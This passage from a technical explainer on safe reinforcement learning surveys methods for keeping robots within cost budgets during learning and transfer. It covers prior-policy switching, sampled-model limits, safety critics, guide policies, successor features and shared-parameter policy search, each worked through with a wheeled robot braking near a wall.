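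Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough weight λ, this estimate is never below the prior policy's worst plausible cost. The learner's action goes ahead if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d

and otherwise the prior policy acts.

In an example without discounting, the budget d is 1.0 and the robot has already incurred a cost of 0.4 when the learner proposes to pass close to an obstacle. The model predicts a further cost of 0.3, and the uncertainty penalty is 0.4. The total is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.1, which exceeds the budget, so the prior policy acts instead. In a later episode, the robot reaches the same situation with the same cost incurred, but it has since collected data on similar manoeuvres, which reduces the penalty to 0.1. The total is now 0.8, so the robot takes the learner's proposed action.

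The rule works because the robot always keeps enough of its budget to finish with the prior policy. An action passes the check only if the budget covers both that action and the prior policy's expected cost afterwards. If the next proposal fails the check, the prior policy takes over, and the budget already covers its expected cost from that point. As a side effect, the robot may take more risk after an episode has gone well for a while, because it has spent less of its budget.

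The first theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode of training. It assumes that:

- random disturbances are independent and follow a normal distribution with a fixed variance;
- the dynamics, reward and cost have known Lipschitz constants;
- the dynamics have an RKHS norm below a known bound B;
- the prior policy is safe under every model that is plausible at the start;
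- the true dynamics stay within the error bars.

Fiedler and colleagues criticise SafeOpt for making the third assumption, and their objection applies here too. A builder who cannot state B for a single braking curve is unlikely to be able to state it for all the dynamics of a robot.

Between episodes, the learner trains inside the learned model, where collisions are harmless. The simulated episode ends as soon as the switching rule would hand control to the prior policy. The learner then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the prior policy would have earned from that point.

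If the prior policy would gain another 3 metres towards the goal, but a different manoeuvre that never triggers the switch would gain 5, training favours that manoeuvre. If there is no such manoeuvre, the learner loses little by leaving the rest of the episode to the prior policy. When Wendl and colleagues let the simulated episodes continue past the switch, costs stayed high on two tasks because the learner had no signal that it was triggering the prior policy.

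The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. Without it, the robot could get stuck with a mediocre policy, because the data needed to prove a better one safe may come from places with little reward. The wheeled robot might have to practise braking on a rough patch off its route before it can show that a shortcut across rough floor is safe.

The second theorem limits the regret, or lost reward, over N episodes:

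R(N) ≤ O( Γ^(7/2) √N )

The theorem makes the same assumptions and also requires the best permitted policy to stay strictly below the budget. Γ measures how much one can learn about the dynamics from the data. If Γ grows slowly enough with N, the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. For example, if Γ did not grow at all, four times as many episodes would double the bound on the total loss and halve the bound on the average. Earlier methods with comparable safety proofs guaranteed only that the final policy would be good, so the robot could perform arbitrarily badly until then.

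### Enforcing the limit on every sampled model

An uncertainty penalty can be too cautious because it also counts harmless uncertainty. Suppose the plausible models of the wheeled robot predict that it brakes at 1.8 to 2.2 m/s². At 1.5 m/s, it needs between 0.51 and 0.63 m to stop. If the wall is 0.7 m away, the robot stops in time under every model, and the true cost is zero. But the models predict different speeds at each of the roughly eight steps it takes to stop. If each step adds a penalty of 0.01, the total is about 0.08. This exceeds a budget of 0.05, so the prior policy would take over unnecessarily.

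Vignola and colleagues raise this objection against earlier methods, including SOOPER. Their algorithm, published in May 2026, draws M complete models at random from a Gaussian process. It then looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward that stays within a slightly reduced budget under every one of them:

C(π, fᵐ) ≤ d − Δ for m = 1, …, M

In the braking example, every sampled model predicts that the robot stops before the wall, so it may brake at that point. The robot follows the chosen policy for the whole episode, without switching to a prior policy.

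The safety proof needs only one of the sampled models to be nearly right. With enough samples, it is very likely that at least one differs from the true dynamics by no more than a small amount ζ in any state variable, for every state and action. The expected costs under that model and under the true dynamics then differ by at most

Δ = ζ √n T² C_max / σ

where n is the number of state variables, T the number of steps in an episode, C_max the highest cost per step and σ the standard deviation of the random disturbances. Nobody has to know which sample is the good one, because the policy meets the limit on all of them. After each episode, the algorithm clips the samples so that they stay within the latest error bars. As the samples come closer to the truth, more policies pass the test.

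Vignola and colleagues also replace the exploration bonus, which they consider hard to tune, with a requirement that each policy pass through a minimum amount of uncertainty. The requirement has no effect if the policy with the highest reward already meets it. Training stops once no safe policy can meet it, because there is then little left to learn.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that training ends after finitely many episodes, with a policy almost as good as the best one the robot can reach through safe changes. The proofs assume normally distributed disturbances, a known B, and a first policy that stays below the budget with some margin under every initially plausible model. The result about the final policy needs further conditions on the kernel and the starting model.

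Widening gradually from a safe policy may never reach some good policies. Suppose a pillar stands in the middle of the corridor and the first policy steers the robot past it on the left. Passing on the right is faster, but any gradual change from one route to the other goes through policies that drive the robot into the pillar. The proof therefore does not guarantee that the robot will find the faster route.

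### Tests on a race car and in simulation

Both teams tested their methods on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a set of tyres. A computer updated the car's controls 60 times per second, but delays in the controls and position measurements made the car hard to control. The penalty for a collision increased with the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch was penalized much less than a crash.

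Wendl and colleagues ran the training five times, each time starting from a policy trained in simulation. By the end, SOOPER earned about twice as much reward as this prior policy, and the average measured cost stayed within the budget throughout. When they started instead from a policy trained on the 25,000 recorded steps, SOOPER again improved on it without exceeding the budget.

Vignola and colleagues also began with 25,000 recorded steps, then trained for 75 episodes in each of three runs. They set the cost budget at 15, which allowed light contact with the tyres but not hard collisions. The reward rose above that of the starting policy, and the cost stayed within the budget. A version that applied the limit only to the average of the models' cost predictions had higher costs during training.

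These results are encouraging because a fast real vehicle improved through its own driving while its average cost stayed within the budget. But there are too few runs to show how often training would exceed the budget. If one run in four did, five runs in a row would still all stay within it 24% of the time.

The simulated tests are broader, covering five tasks. Wendl and colleagues trained prior policies on slightly wrong dynamics, then continued training on the correct dynamics. SOOPER stayed within the budget on all five tasks, and its reward was about equal to or higher than that of every competitor that also did so. It also stayed within the budget when they added random errors of up to 0.25 to commands that ranged from −1 to 1, although the proof does not cover such errors.

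Vignola and colleagues first tested their method with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and on a cart with a pole. Their method kept the average cost within the limit in every episode, while a version that used only the best-guess model exceeded it on both tasks.

They then compared a neural network version of their method with SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with 25 training runs each. Their method stayed within the limit throughout and earned more reward than the other safe methods. This supports the complaint that SOOPER's penalties are too cautious. Four people worked on both methods, which makes an unfair comparison less likely. They did not compare the two methods on the real car.

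### Where practice leaves the proof

None of these experiments met all the conditions of the proof behind its method.

| Experiment | What the proof requires | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt on the drone | error bars calculated from a known bound B | error bars of two standard deviations |
| SOOPER | error bars that contain the true dynamics, and λ from a formula | the spread of several neural networks, and a chosen λ |
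| Sampled models, pendulum and cart | enough samples for one to be close to the truth | 30 samples |
| Sampled models, race car | the same | 5 neural networks |

The researchers used neural networks because a Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the race car's model had 45 inputs. They trained several networks on the same data and used the spread of the networks' predictions as the error bar. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in practice, but nothing guarantees that the true value lies within the spread. Vignola and colleagues say that their theorems do not apply to the neural network version.

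The formulas can also demand impossible values. SOOPER's proof sets

λ = C̄ × γ/(1 − γ) × (1 + √n) × β/σ

where C̄ is the larger of the highest cost per step and a bound on the kernel. For the wheeled robot, let C̄ = 1, γ = 0.99, n = 2, β = 3 and σ = 0.05. Then λ is about 14,000. A model uncertainty of just 0.0001 would add 1.4 to the predicted cost at every step, and the learner would hardly ever get to act.

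For sampled models, the required number is

M ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p), with p = exp( −n (B²/2 + φ) )

where φ grows as ζ shrinks. With n = 2, B = 2, φ = 3 and δ = 0.05, M is about 66,000. Raising B to 3 increases it to almost 10 million. For 30 samples to be enough, each would need a chance of nearly 10% of being close to the truth.

Even these figures are too optimistic for the wheeled robot. With 200 steps per episode and disturbances of 0.05, Δ is about 1.1 million times ζ. To keep Δ below a budget of 0.05, ζ would have to be less than 0.00000005, and φ would then be far larger than 3. Vignola and colleagues call their formula a conservative worst-case bound and report that far fewer samples were enough in practice. Their 30-sample results, however, come from a faster sampling method that the proof does not cover.

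The proofs are still useful because they show which parts the robot's safety depends on. In SOOPER, much depends on the prior policy, which the builder can test directly. With a cost of 1 per collision and a budget of 0.05, about 60 runs without a collision give 95% confidence that the prior policy is within budget. As with a recovery policy, the test should also include runs that start from states where the learner might hand over control.

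Both SOOPER and the sampled-model method also assume that the dynamics never change. Suppose the wheeled robot has driven 500 episodes on a dry floor, and then someone mops the floor. Its error bars are still narrow around the dry-floor braking distance, which is now too short, so it will allow late braking that it would have ruled out on its first day, when its error bars were wide.

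## Reusing safety knowledge from earlier tasks

After someone mops the floor, the wheeled robot can reuse some of what it learned before. The builder has to work out which parts of that knowledge still hold, because each kind is valid only if the two tasks share certain features.

| What the robot carries over | What the two tasks must share |
|---|---|
| A safety critic, which estimates the chance of future failure | The definition of failure, the effects of actions near danger, and the states and actions the robot will meet |
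| A cautious guide policy | The available actions, the way costs arise, and a safety budget at least as large as before |
| Predictions of future events | The dynamics, and a set of events from which the builder can calculate both reward and cost |
| Measured data | A known or learnable relation between old and new results |
| A whole safety filter | A type of limit, or a robot body, similar to those in training |

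Policy parameters can also be shared over many tasks, which raises problems of its own.

Whether the critic can be reused also depends on its inputs. A critic that takes in the robot's speed and its distance from the nearest wall still works when the walls are in new places, whereas one that takes in the robot's position in the old corridor has only learned where the old walls were.

### Learning about danger where failure is tolerable

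A safety critic has to learn from failures, so it should be trained where failures do little harm. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) suggest using a simulator, a slow-moving robot or records of past accidents. Their algorithm, SQRL, trains a critic and a policy on an easy practice task. The critic then restricts which actions the robot may try while learning a harder task.

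The builder supplies an indicator I(s), which is 1 if state s is a failure, such as a fall, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode. The critic learns the risk of taking action a in state s from a recursive equation:

Q_safe(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ_safe × E[ Q_safe(s′, a′) ]

Here s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's next action. After a failure, the risk is 1. Otherwise it is the average risk one step later, multiplied by a discount γ_safe. The critic can therefore learn from single steps. A collision first raises the estimate for the step just before it, then for the step before that, and so on.

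Srinivasan and colleagues normally set γ_safe to 0.7 and reject any action with an estimated risk above ε = 0.1. Suppose that the wheeled robot considers speeding up near the wall. There is a 20% chance that it hits the wall in the next step, and otherwise it reaches a state with a risk of 0.05. The estimate is

0.7 × (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.05) ≈ 0.17

so the robot may not speed up. If braking reduces the chance of an immediate collision to 2%, the estimate falls to about 0.05, and the robot may brake.

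This rejection step is called *masking*. The policy proposes several actions, the algorithm discards the risky ones, and the robot uses the policy to choose among the rest. If every proposal is too risky, the robot takes the least risky one. During practice, the algorithm favours actions just below the threshold, because the critic learns most from them about where danger begins.

The critic's estimates also depend on how the robot behaves after the action. If the practice data come from an unsafe early policy, even gentle braking looks dangerous, because the robot often took an unsafe action afterwards. SQRL therefore trains the critic on recent runs in which masking was already in use.

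On the new task, the robot starts from the practised policy and keeps masking its actions. The algorithm also changes the policy so that it proposes fewer risky actions in the first place. It maximises the average of

r(s, a) + ν (ε − Q_safe(s, a))

plus a bonus for varied behaviour. The weight ν increases when the average risk is above ε and decreases when it is below.

SQRL was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, a robot with noisy movements had to reach a goal by crossing a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by taking a longer way round. The robot had a fall rate of 1% while learning. In a separate test of the threshold ε, the robot took the longer way with ε = 0.05 and the bridge with ε = 0.2, so a builder can use ε to choose how much risk the robot takes.

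In the second task, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 m/s and then had to learn to walk at 0.4 m/s. It fell about 5% of the time, while a robot with the same kind of practice but no critic fell about three times as often. In the third task, a five-fingered hand had to rotate a cube further than it had in practice. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but it performed worse than learning without a critic, because the critic was too cautious.

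These results are good evidence that a critic from an easy task can prevent failures in a harder version of it, but weaker evidence that the critic will work on a different floor. In one test, the researchers raised the friction under the walking robot's feet by 25%, and in another they varied friction and mass at random. More grip helps a robot stop, so the first test did not cover the loss of grip that would endanger the wheeled robot.

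### What the proof assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that masking keeps the discounted probability of failure below ε throughout learning on the new task. They make four assumptions, and say that their experiments do not rely on them:

- The critic's estimate is exactly right for every state and action in the practice data.
- An action either cannot cause a failure in the next step or causes it with a probability above ε. With ε = 0.1, brakes that fail once in a thousand uses violate this.
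- Every state that is not yet a failure offers an action that can lead to another such state. A robot moving at 1.5 m/s, 1 cm from a wall, has no such action.
- The practice data cover every state and action that the robot meets in the new task.

The result also concerns discounted risk, which can be low even when a crash is certain. With γ_safe = 0.7, a certain crash seven steps away has an estimated risk of 0.7⁷ ≈ 0.08, which is below the threshold. Suppose the wheeled robot is 0.95 m from the wall, moving at 2 m/s on the dry floor. It needs 1 m to stop, so a crash is unavoidable. But under full braking the crash comes in the eighth step, so the estimated risk is only about 0.06 and the robot receives no warning. A builder should choose a discount that gives the critic a horizon at least as long as the robot's stopping time.

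The assumption about coverage is the hardest to meet, because the new task is meant to make the robot do something new. A critic is a neural network, so it produces a number for any input, including states unlike any in its training data. If the wheeled robot never exceeded 1 m/s during practice, its critic's estimates at 2 m/s are guesses. Srinivasan and colleagues identify such inputs as a problem for future work.

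### The dry-floor robot on a slippery floor

Full coverage is still not enough. Suppose that the wheeled robot has trained its critic on the dry floor and is now 0.7 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s. On the dry floor it needs 0.5625 m to stop, so the critic correctly rates full braking as safe. If the next floor halves its braking to 1 m/s², it needs

1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m

and it is 42.5 cm short. Even under full braking it hits the wall after about 0.58 s, at 0.92 m/s. Masking can't prevent the crash, because no safe action is left. At this speed, the critic is wrong at every distance between 0.5625 m and 1.125 m. The robot can no longer stop, but the critic still rates braking as safe.

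The practice data may contain this exact state and action hundreds of times, but the prediction fails because the same action now has a different result. The proof applies failure probabilities from the practice task to the new one without accounting for a change in dynamics. It therefore also requires that actions near danger be at least as safe in the new task as in practice.

A change in the other direction is much less serious. If the robot practises on the slippery floor and then moves to the dry one, it starts braking at 1.125 m when 0.5625 m would be enough, so it loses time but does not crash. A builder who can choose the practice floor should therefore choose the most slippery one the robot is likely to encounter.

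### A guide policy that knows only about danger

The robot can also carry over a policy that behaves safely, instead of a critic that rejects actions. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) calls its version SaGui, short for "safe guide". The guide learns in a simulator or laboratory without information about the robot's later task, so one guide can help with many tasks. It has a cost budget and is rewarded only for exploring widely, so it learns to explore without doing much harm.

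For each new job, a second policy, the *student*, learns the task itself. In the more successful version, the student starts every episode. As soon as it incurs a cost, the guide takes control until the episode ends. The student also earns a bonus for choosing actions that the guide would be likely to choose:

r′ = r + β log π_guide(a | s)

The weight β on imitating the guide rises while the student exceeds the safety budget and falls once the student is safe, so the student mainly imitates the guide at first and focuses on the task later.

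Yang and colleagues prove that a guide that is safe in practice is also safe in the new task, under three conditions. Both tasks must have the same actions, and the practice budget must be no larger than the new task's. The guide must also observe everything that affects future cost, so that when two situations look the same to it, every action has the same expected cost in both. The guide doesn't need to observe the goal, because the goal doesn't affect the chance of a collision, but a guide that cannot sense whether the floor is wet fails this condition. The proof covers only the guide, so the evidence for the student's safety comes from experiments.

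Those experiments used Safety Gym, with three layouts and ten training runs for each method. The hardest layout had eight hazards in random places. Only SaGui and a method that started with an expert policy already trained on the target task stayed within the budget throughout training. A builder would rarely have such a policy.

Two standard algorithms exceeded the budget early in training, and in the hardest layout they never became safe. Training them on a similar task first did not make them safe, and sometimes made them worse. A safe starting policy is therefore not enough if the learning algorithm is free to change it. The student also needs to choose some of the actions during training. When the guide chose them all, the robot stayed safe, but the student did not learn a policy that was both safe and good at the task.

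The comparison leaves out the harm done while the guide was learning. The switching rule is also suitable only if the first cost is tolerable. If the wheeled robot records a cost only when it hits the wall, the guide takes over only after the crash. To avoid this, the builder would have to add a cost for coming too close, as in the earlier example of a 10 cm warning zone.

### Predictions of future events

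Some new tasks change only the robot's goals or safety rules. A delivery robot may have the same corridors and brakes as before but a different destination, or a stricter rule about passing close to people. It can then reuse its predictions of what will happen and recalculate the value of those events.

The builder first lists the events that matter as numbers φ, such as metres gained and steps spent near a wall. For each old policy i, the robot learns how much of each event to expect:

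ψᵢ(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

These totals are called *successor features*. If the new task gives each event a reward weight w_r and a cost weight w_c, the expected reward of policy i is ψᵢ · w_r and its expected cost is ψᵢ · w_c. The robot can evaluate an old policy on a new task with a few multiplications, without driving.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, added a cost limit to this method. At each step, their robot compares all actions under all old policies and takes the action with the highest value of

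ψᵢ(s, a) · w_r − λ ψᵢ(s, a) · w_c

The multiplier λ is the number of points subtracted from a policy's score for each unit of cost, and the robot has to estimate it again for each task. Suppose that one old policy gains 8 metres with 4 steps near the wall, another gains 6 metres with 1 step near it, and the budget is 2 steps. If a metre earns 1 point, λ = 1 gives scores of 4 and 5, so the robot chooses the second policy and stays within its budget. If a metre earns 3 points in the next task, the same λ gives scores of 20 and 17, so the robot chooses the first policy and exceeds its budget. It needs a λ above 2 to choose the second policy in this task.

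The algorithm finds λ by repeatedly picking the old policy with the best score, then raising λ if that policy's cost is over the new limit and lowering it otherwise. This works only if an old policy or a mixture of old policies can meet the limit.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of 128 tasks in a simulated grid of four rooms with traps, where the values of objects changed from task to task. They also tested it on a two-jointed arm and in Safety Gym. The method generally had fewer failures than two other transfer methods, and it clearly outperformed two methods that learned every task from scratch. In the grid, keeping λ fixed at 0 or 1 led to more failures than re-estimating it.

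The remaining failures came from random moves, which the robot made in 12% of its steps in the grid to explore. A random move can end in a trap however good the predictions are. When Feng and colleagues switched off these moves after task 64, failures almost stopped. A robot that continues to explore would need a filter on its random moves as well.

Successor features do not help on the slippery floor. They predict events under the old dynamics, so their predicted steps near the wall would be as wrong as the critic's estimate. The method also handles only a limited set of actions, so the researchers had to reduce the arm's continuous movements to nine choices.

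### Using old measurements to reach new safe regions

A robot that gradually widens its safe region may never find a separate safe region, such as the one containing the faster route on the other side of the pillar. Data from an earlier task can let the robot find it.

*Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* (Li, Duennbier and colleagues, 2024) proves that an algorithm using an ordinary Gaussian process can explore only a limited distance from its measurements. Farther away, the error bars are too wide for it to classify any setting as safe. In the paper's numerical example, exploration can reach at most about 0.56 units from the nearest measurement. A second safe region lies more than 0.7 units away, so the algorithm never finds it.

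Their method models both tasks together. In its main version, it treats the new function as the old one plus a difference:

new(x) = old(x) + difference(x)

If the robot has plenty of old measurements around setting x, it is uncertain mainly about how the new task differs from the old one there. If it expects that difference to be small, the error bar is narrow even where the robot has made no new measurements. In the numerical example, modelling the tasks jointly made the second safe region accessible.

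Li and colleagues compared their method with exploration using only the new task's data, on four kinds of synthetic function and recorded engine data. In the largest test, a 13-input engine model started with 500 measurements from a related engine and 20 from the new one, then added 200 more. Across the six datasets, the method generally needed fewer new measurements and explored a larger safe region. It classified unsafe settings as safe about as rarely as exploration without the old data.

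However, they kept only the one- and two-dimensional synthetic examples in which each safe region of the new task had a safe counterpart in the old one. Their error bars are two standard deviations wide, a rule of thumb that Fiedler and colleagues criticise. Each model allows a setting up to a 2.275% chance of being unsafe. If all 200 engine measurements had exactly that chance, four or five of them would be unsafe on average.

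Expecting too small a difference between tasks is dangerous. Suppose trials on the dry floor showed that the wheeled robot stops 0.34 m from the wall if it brakes 0.9 m away at 1.5 m/s. If the builder expects floors to change this gap by about 0.1 m (one standard deviation), the low end of the error bar is 0.14 m, and the setting looks safe before any trial on the new floor. But the slippery floor adds 0.56 m to the stopping distance, and the robot crashes. A few new measurements, with the robot braking much farther from the wall, would have revealed the difference before the crash.

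### One filter for many limits or many robots

Two studies from 2026 try to reuse a whole safety filter. Both train a neural network to approximate the Hamilton-Jacobi value described earlier.

*Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, August 2026) describes a safety filter whose limit is written as a sentence, such as "avoid the wine bottle". A pretrained robot model turns the camera images, the sentence and the robot's position into a list of numbers, which the filter uses to judge each action. A user can therefore change the limit without training a new filter.

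The filter does respond to the sentence. In a test with two objects on the table, the researchers steered a simulated arm towards each in turn. While picking up a block, the arm touched the object that the sentence told it to avoid in 26% of runs and the other object in 74%. But when the researchers replaced both with objects that the filter had not seen in training, collisions with the forbidden object rose to 52%. In a table-wiping task, the same change raised them from 38% to 56%.

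The filter learned from exact distances in the simulator, which are not available for limits such as "don't spill the drink". The researchers therefore tested whether general vision-language models could recognise failures from images. The best of eleven models identified 95.2% of safe scenes but only 56.4% of failures. A filter trained on that model's labels would treat many failures as safe.

In September, the same team turned from new limits to new robots. In *CrossSafe*, Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026) trained one filter for several two-armed robots. The same hand movement can be safe for one robot but push another's elbow into an obstacle, so the filter receives the position and speed of every arm segment. It responds to danger by moving individual joints. The researchers trained it on four simulated robots, tested it on a fifth, and repeated this until each of the five had been left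 out of training.

| Test in simulation | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in language, picking up a block | 76% | 46% | 100% | 40% |
| Limits in language, wiping a table | 84% | 72% | 62% | 6% |
| CrossSafe, robots seen in training | 64.1% | 39.8% | 32.2% | 23.7% |
| CrossSafe, new robot | 64.1% | 49.8% | 32.2% | 29.4% |

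The language results in the table are for camera input. For wiping, success is the share of dirt removed.

The unfiltered collision rates are high by design. In the CrossSafe tests, for example, the researchers always placed an obstacle in the robot's path and used a planner that ignored it. The filtered rates are still far too high for a real machine. The wheeled robot's budget of 0.05 permits one collision in 20 episodes, while the new robots in the CrossSafe tests collided in about ten. Neither filter has a formal guarantee, and the researchers have not tested CrossSafe on hardware. CrossSafe also took 73 milliseconds to check one action on their graphics processor, while the simulated robots needed a command every 40 milliseconds.

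Training on a wider variety of robots seems to help. With filters trained on a single robot, other robots collided in 54.4% of episodes, compared with 49.8% for filters trained on four. But the results varied widely between robots. On the ARX-X5, a new robot, the filter reduced collisions from 75.2% to 40.0%. On the Piper, also new, collisions rose from 51.6% to 56.0%. With 250 episodes, a rise of that size could be chance, but there is no sign that the filter protected the Piper. When the Piper was among the training robots, the filter reduced its collisions to 29.3%.

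### Checks before reuse

The builder can look for the most dangerous mismatch by testing the new task where a failure would be harmless. The wheeled robot can brake from 0.5 m/s in open space. If it stops within 6.25 cm, it is braking at 2 m/s², as on the dry floor. If it needs 12.5 cm, its braking is

0.5² / (2 × 0.125) = 1 m/s²

and its old critic is unsafe near walls. An error of 1 cm in the longer distance changes the result by less than 10%. The robot should repeat the test on several patches of floor, and the builder should use the lowest result with some margin.

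A failed braking test does not always mean training a new critic. In this simple case, the robot can keep the dry-floor critic if it enters half the true distance to the wall, because

v² ≤ 2 × 1 × x is the same condition as v² ≤ 2 × 2 × (x/2)

At 0.7 m, the critic would receive 0.35 m, which is less than the 0.5625 m it learned the robot needs. No such simple correction exists for a critic that works from camera images, so the builder would have to retrain it.

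The conditions in the proofs suggest further checks:

1. Compare the new limit with the old one. A guide that learned under a budget of 0.05 has not shown that it can meet a budget of 0.01. A critic that learned about walls may know nothing about people's feet.
2. Compare the states and actions in the first slow runs with the practice data. If the robot is faster, more heavily loaded or closer to obstacles than it ever was in practice, the builder should not rely on the critic there.
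3. Before each cautious trial, record what the old knowledge predicts, such as the gap that will remain after braking. Compare it with the measured gap. This reveals errors without waiting for a crash.
4. In simulation, run the new task both with and without the transferred knowledge. The Piper's results would have looked like ordinary imperfect protection if the researchers had not also measured its collisions without a filter.

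Until the robot passes these checks, it should use a prior policy that is safe on the worst floor it could meet.

### Signs of harmful transfer

Transfer can start well and become harmful later, for instance when a dry floor gets wet during the day. The earliest sign on the wheeled robot is likely to be a consistent error in one direction. If the robot repeatedly stops 5 cm closer to the wall than predicted, it has lost braking power, even if it has not hit anything.

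When a failure or near miss occurs, the builder should look up the critic's risk estimate from just before it. Some failures at a high estimated risk are normal, because the robot may have had no better action. Repeated failures at a low estimate mean that the critic underestimates the danger. Raising the level of caution slightly will not help much, since the estimates are wrong.

Fewer interventions by a safety filter are a good sign only if near misses also decrease. When Tabbara and colleagues gave the table-wiping robot unfamiliar objects, it touched both permitted and forbidden ones more often, and they concluded that the filter was intervening less.

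Transfer can also make the robot too cautious, as in the cube task. The robot has few failures, but its reward stops improving and the critic rejects most of its proposed actions. The builder can then collect new data in the situations where the critic rejects most actions, starting at low speed, and retrain the critic on the results. This is safer than raising the risk threshold everywhere.

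## Keeping shared policy parameters inside safety limits

Besides a safety critic or a guide policy, a robot can carry over the policies themselves. If it has to approach walls with many different loads and brakes, it will need similar policies for these tasks, and lifelong policy search builds them all from the same few parts. Improving a part then changes every policy that uses it, including policies that were already safe. *Safe Policy Search for Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Sublinear Regret* (Bou Ammar, Tutunov and Eaton, 2015) was the first paper to combine this kind of learning with safety limits.

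### A policy with two parameters

Let the wheeled robot choose its acceleration with the rule

acceleration = α₁x − α₂v

where x is its distance from the wall and v its speed towards it. The first term drives the robot forward and the second slows it down. Learning the task means finding good values for the parameters α = (α₁, α₂).

Some values are safe and others are not. Suppose that the robot's speed in metres per second is at first no greater than its distance in metres. If this stays true, the robot never reaches the wall, because it slows down as it gets closer. At the edge of this condition, where v = x, the distance shrinks at a rate of v and the speed shrinks at a rate of α₂v − α₁x. The speed has to shrink at least as fast as the distance, so the parameters must satisfy

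α₂ − α₁ ≥ 1

With α = (1, 2), a robot that starts 1.5 m away at 1.5 m/s creeps towards the wall without touching it.

### How PG-ELLA shares parameters

The 2015 method extends PG-ELLA, which Bou Ammar, Eaton and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Online Multi-Task Learning for Policy Gradient Methods*. PG-ELLA writes the parameters of each task t as

αₜ = L sₜ

L is a table of building blocks that all tasks share. Each column of L is one block, and the numbers in sₜ set how much of each block task t uses. The method handles a task as follows:

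1. It records trajectories, using a random policy the first time it meets the task and the task's latest policy after that.
2. It calculates improved parameters for this task alone, and estimates how quickly performance drops as the parameters move away from them.
3. It chooses sₜ so that L sₜ comes as close as possible to these parameters, with a penalty that pushes many entries of sₜ to zero.
4. It refits L to all the tasks seen so far, keeping the other tasks' coefficients fixed.

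In simulation, PG-ELLA learned 30 variants each of a spring-mass system, a cart with a pole and a cart with three linked rods, plus 15 variants of a four-rotor drone. It started and finished with better policies than eNAC, a standard method that learned each task separately, and its results improved as it trained on more tasks.

Isele later tested PG-ELLA on real Turtlebots, each with a constant error added to its speed commands. Four robots trained separately for 330 runs each, and only one reached its goal. A fifth robot that used their shared knowledge still learned better than they had. PG-ELLA has no safety limits, and a person had to be present because the robots kept making random movements.

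### How sharing can make a safe policy unsafe

Step 4 changes the policies of earlier tasks without any new driving on those tasks. A later task can therefore improve an earlier policy, which the PG-ELLA paper presents as a benefit, but it can also make that policy dangerous.

Suppose the wheeled robot has learned to approach the wall with L = (1, 2) and s = 1, so its parameters are (1, 2). Its next task is to stop at a painted line with nothing behind it, so rolling over the line does no harm. The best parameters for this task are (2, 2). If we ignore the penalties and weight both parameters equally, step 3 gives s = 1.2 for the new task, and step 4 changes L to about (1.39, 1.80).

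The wall task still has s = 1, so its parameters are now (1.39, 1.80) as well. The difference between them is 0.41, well below the required 1. If the robot starts 1.5 m from the wall at 1.5 m/s, it now hits the wall at about 0.2 m/s, even though the wall, the floor and the brakes haven't changed.

Both tasks' data were correct, and the fit was the best available compromise, but it counted an error that causes a crash the same as any other error of the same size. Bou Ammar and colleagues also warn that sharing without limits can produce policies with unbounded parameters.

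### One round of the 2015 method

In the 2015 method, the designer gives each task a set of linear limits:

Aₜ αₜ ≤ bₜ

Each row of Aₜ, with the matching entry of bₜ, is one limit. The wall rule becomes α₁ − α₂ ≤ −1, so its row is (1, −1) and its entry in bₜ is −1. The learner looks for the L and s that minimise the total loss over all rounds so far while keeping every task seen within its limits. A lower loss means a better fit to the task. A further condition keeps L from becoming too small or too large.

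One round has three steps:

1. The robot records a batch of trajectories for the current task.
2. The algorithm improves L and s without regard to the limits. It updates L with s fixed, then s with L fixed, and repeats.
3. The algorithm *projects* the result, which means replacing it with the nearest L and s that satisfy the limits. It again adjusts L first and then s.

For example, let L = (1, 2), and suppose step 2 gives s = 2, so the parameters are (2, 4). The designer has limited α₂ to 3, perhaps because a stronger reaction to speed makes the robot jerk. With L fixed, α₂ = 2s, so s can be at most 1.5. The projection reduces s to 1.5, and the parameters become (1.5, 3).

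The first parameter has dropped from 2 to 1.5, although no limit applied to it. If the two parameters were independent, the nearest permitted choice would have been (2, 3). Because they share a building block, limiting one also changes the other, which may cost the robot some performance.

The projection can also change L, which affects other tasks. The table compares three ways to satisfy α₂ ≤ 3 and shows how each would affect a wall task with s = 1 if the projection ignored that task's limit.

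| What changes | L | s | This task's parameters | Wall task's parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | (1, 2) | 2 | (2, 4) | (1, 2) |
| Only s | (1, 2) | 1.5 | (1.5, 3) | (1, 2) |
| Only L | (1, 1.5) | 2 | (2, 3) | (1, 1.5) |
| Both, by the smallest total change | (1, 1.73) | 1.73 | (1.73, 3) | (1, 1.73) |

In the last two rows, the wall task no longer satisfies α₂ − α₁ ≥ 1. The projection therefore has to include the limits of all earlier tasks. With L = (1, 1.73), raising the wall task's s to 1.37 would satisfy the limit again.

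The algorithm fully enforces the limits only when it adjusts s. To make the adjustment of L easy to solve, Bou Ammar and colleagues replace each task's limits with a condition on the length, but not the direction, of its parameter vector. The new L may therefore break the limits until the algorithm adjusts s.

Sometimes no value of s satisfies all the limits. Suppose the wall task also requires α₂ ≤ 1.5. With L = (1, 2), the parameters are (s, 2s), so the wall rule requires s ≥ 1 and the new limit requires s ≤ 0.75. Parameters such as (0.4, 1.5) satisfy both limits, but no value of s produces them with this L. The software must detect this and keep the robot still, because the latest proposal does not satisfy the limits.

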